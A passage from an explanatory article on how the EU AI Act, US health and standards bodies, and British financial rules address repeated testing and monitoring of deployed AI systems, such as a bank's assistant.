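The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring repeated testing. Dussert quotes Article 9(2), which requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk through a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's lifecycle. The passage sets no interval and doesn't mention red-teaming. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They may not cover the bank's assistant, since the high-risk category is for uses such as deciding who gets credit.

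According to Zhou, the US Food and Drug Administration and the World Health Organization both stress continued monitoring of AI systems in healthcare, but their guidance describes what companies must demonstrate without specifying how they should test.

American guidance on monitoring is also at an early stage. CAISI, part of NIST, held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and calls monitoring after release a crucial practice. The resulting report, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), sets out gaps and open questions and quotes practitioners' repeated requests for guidance on methods.

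A British bank can't wait for that guidance, because financial rules already apply to its checks, as they did to Starling's.
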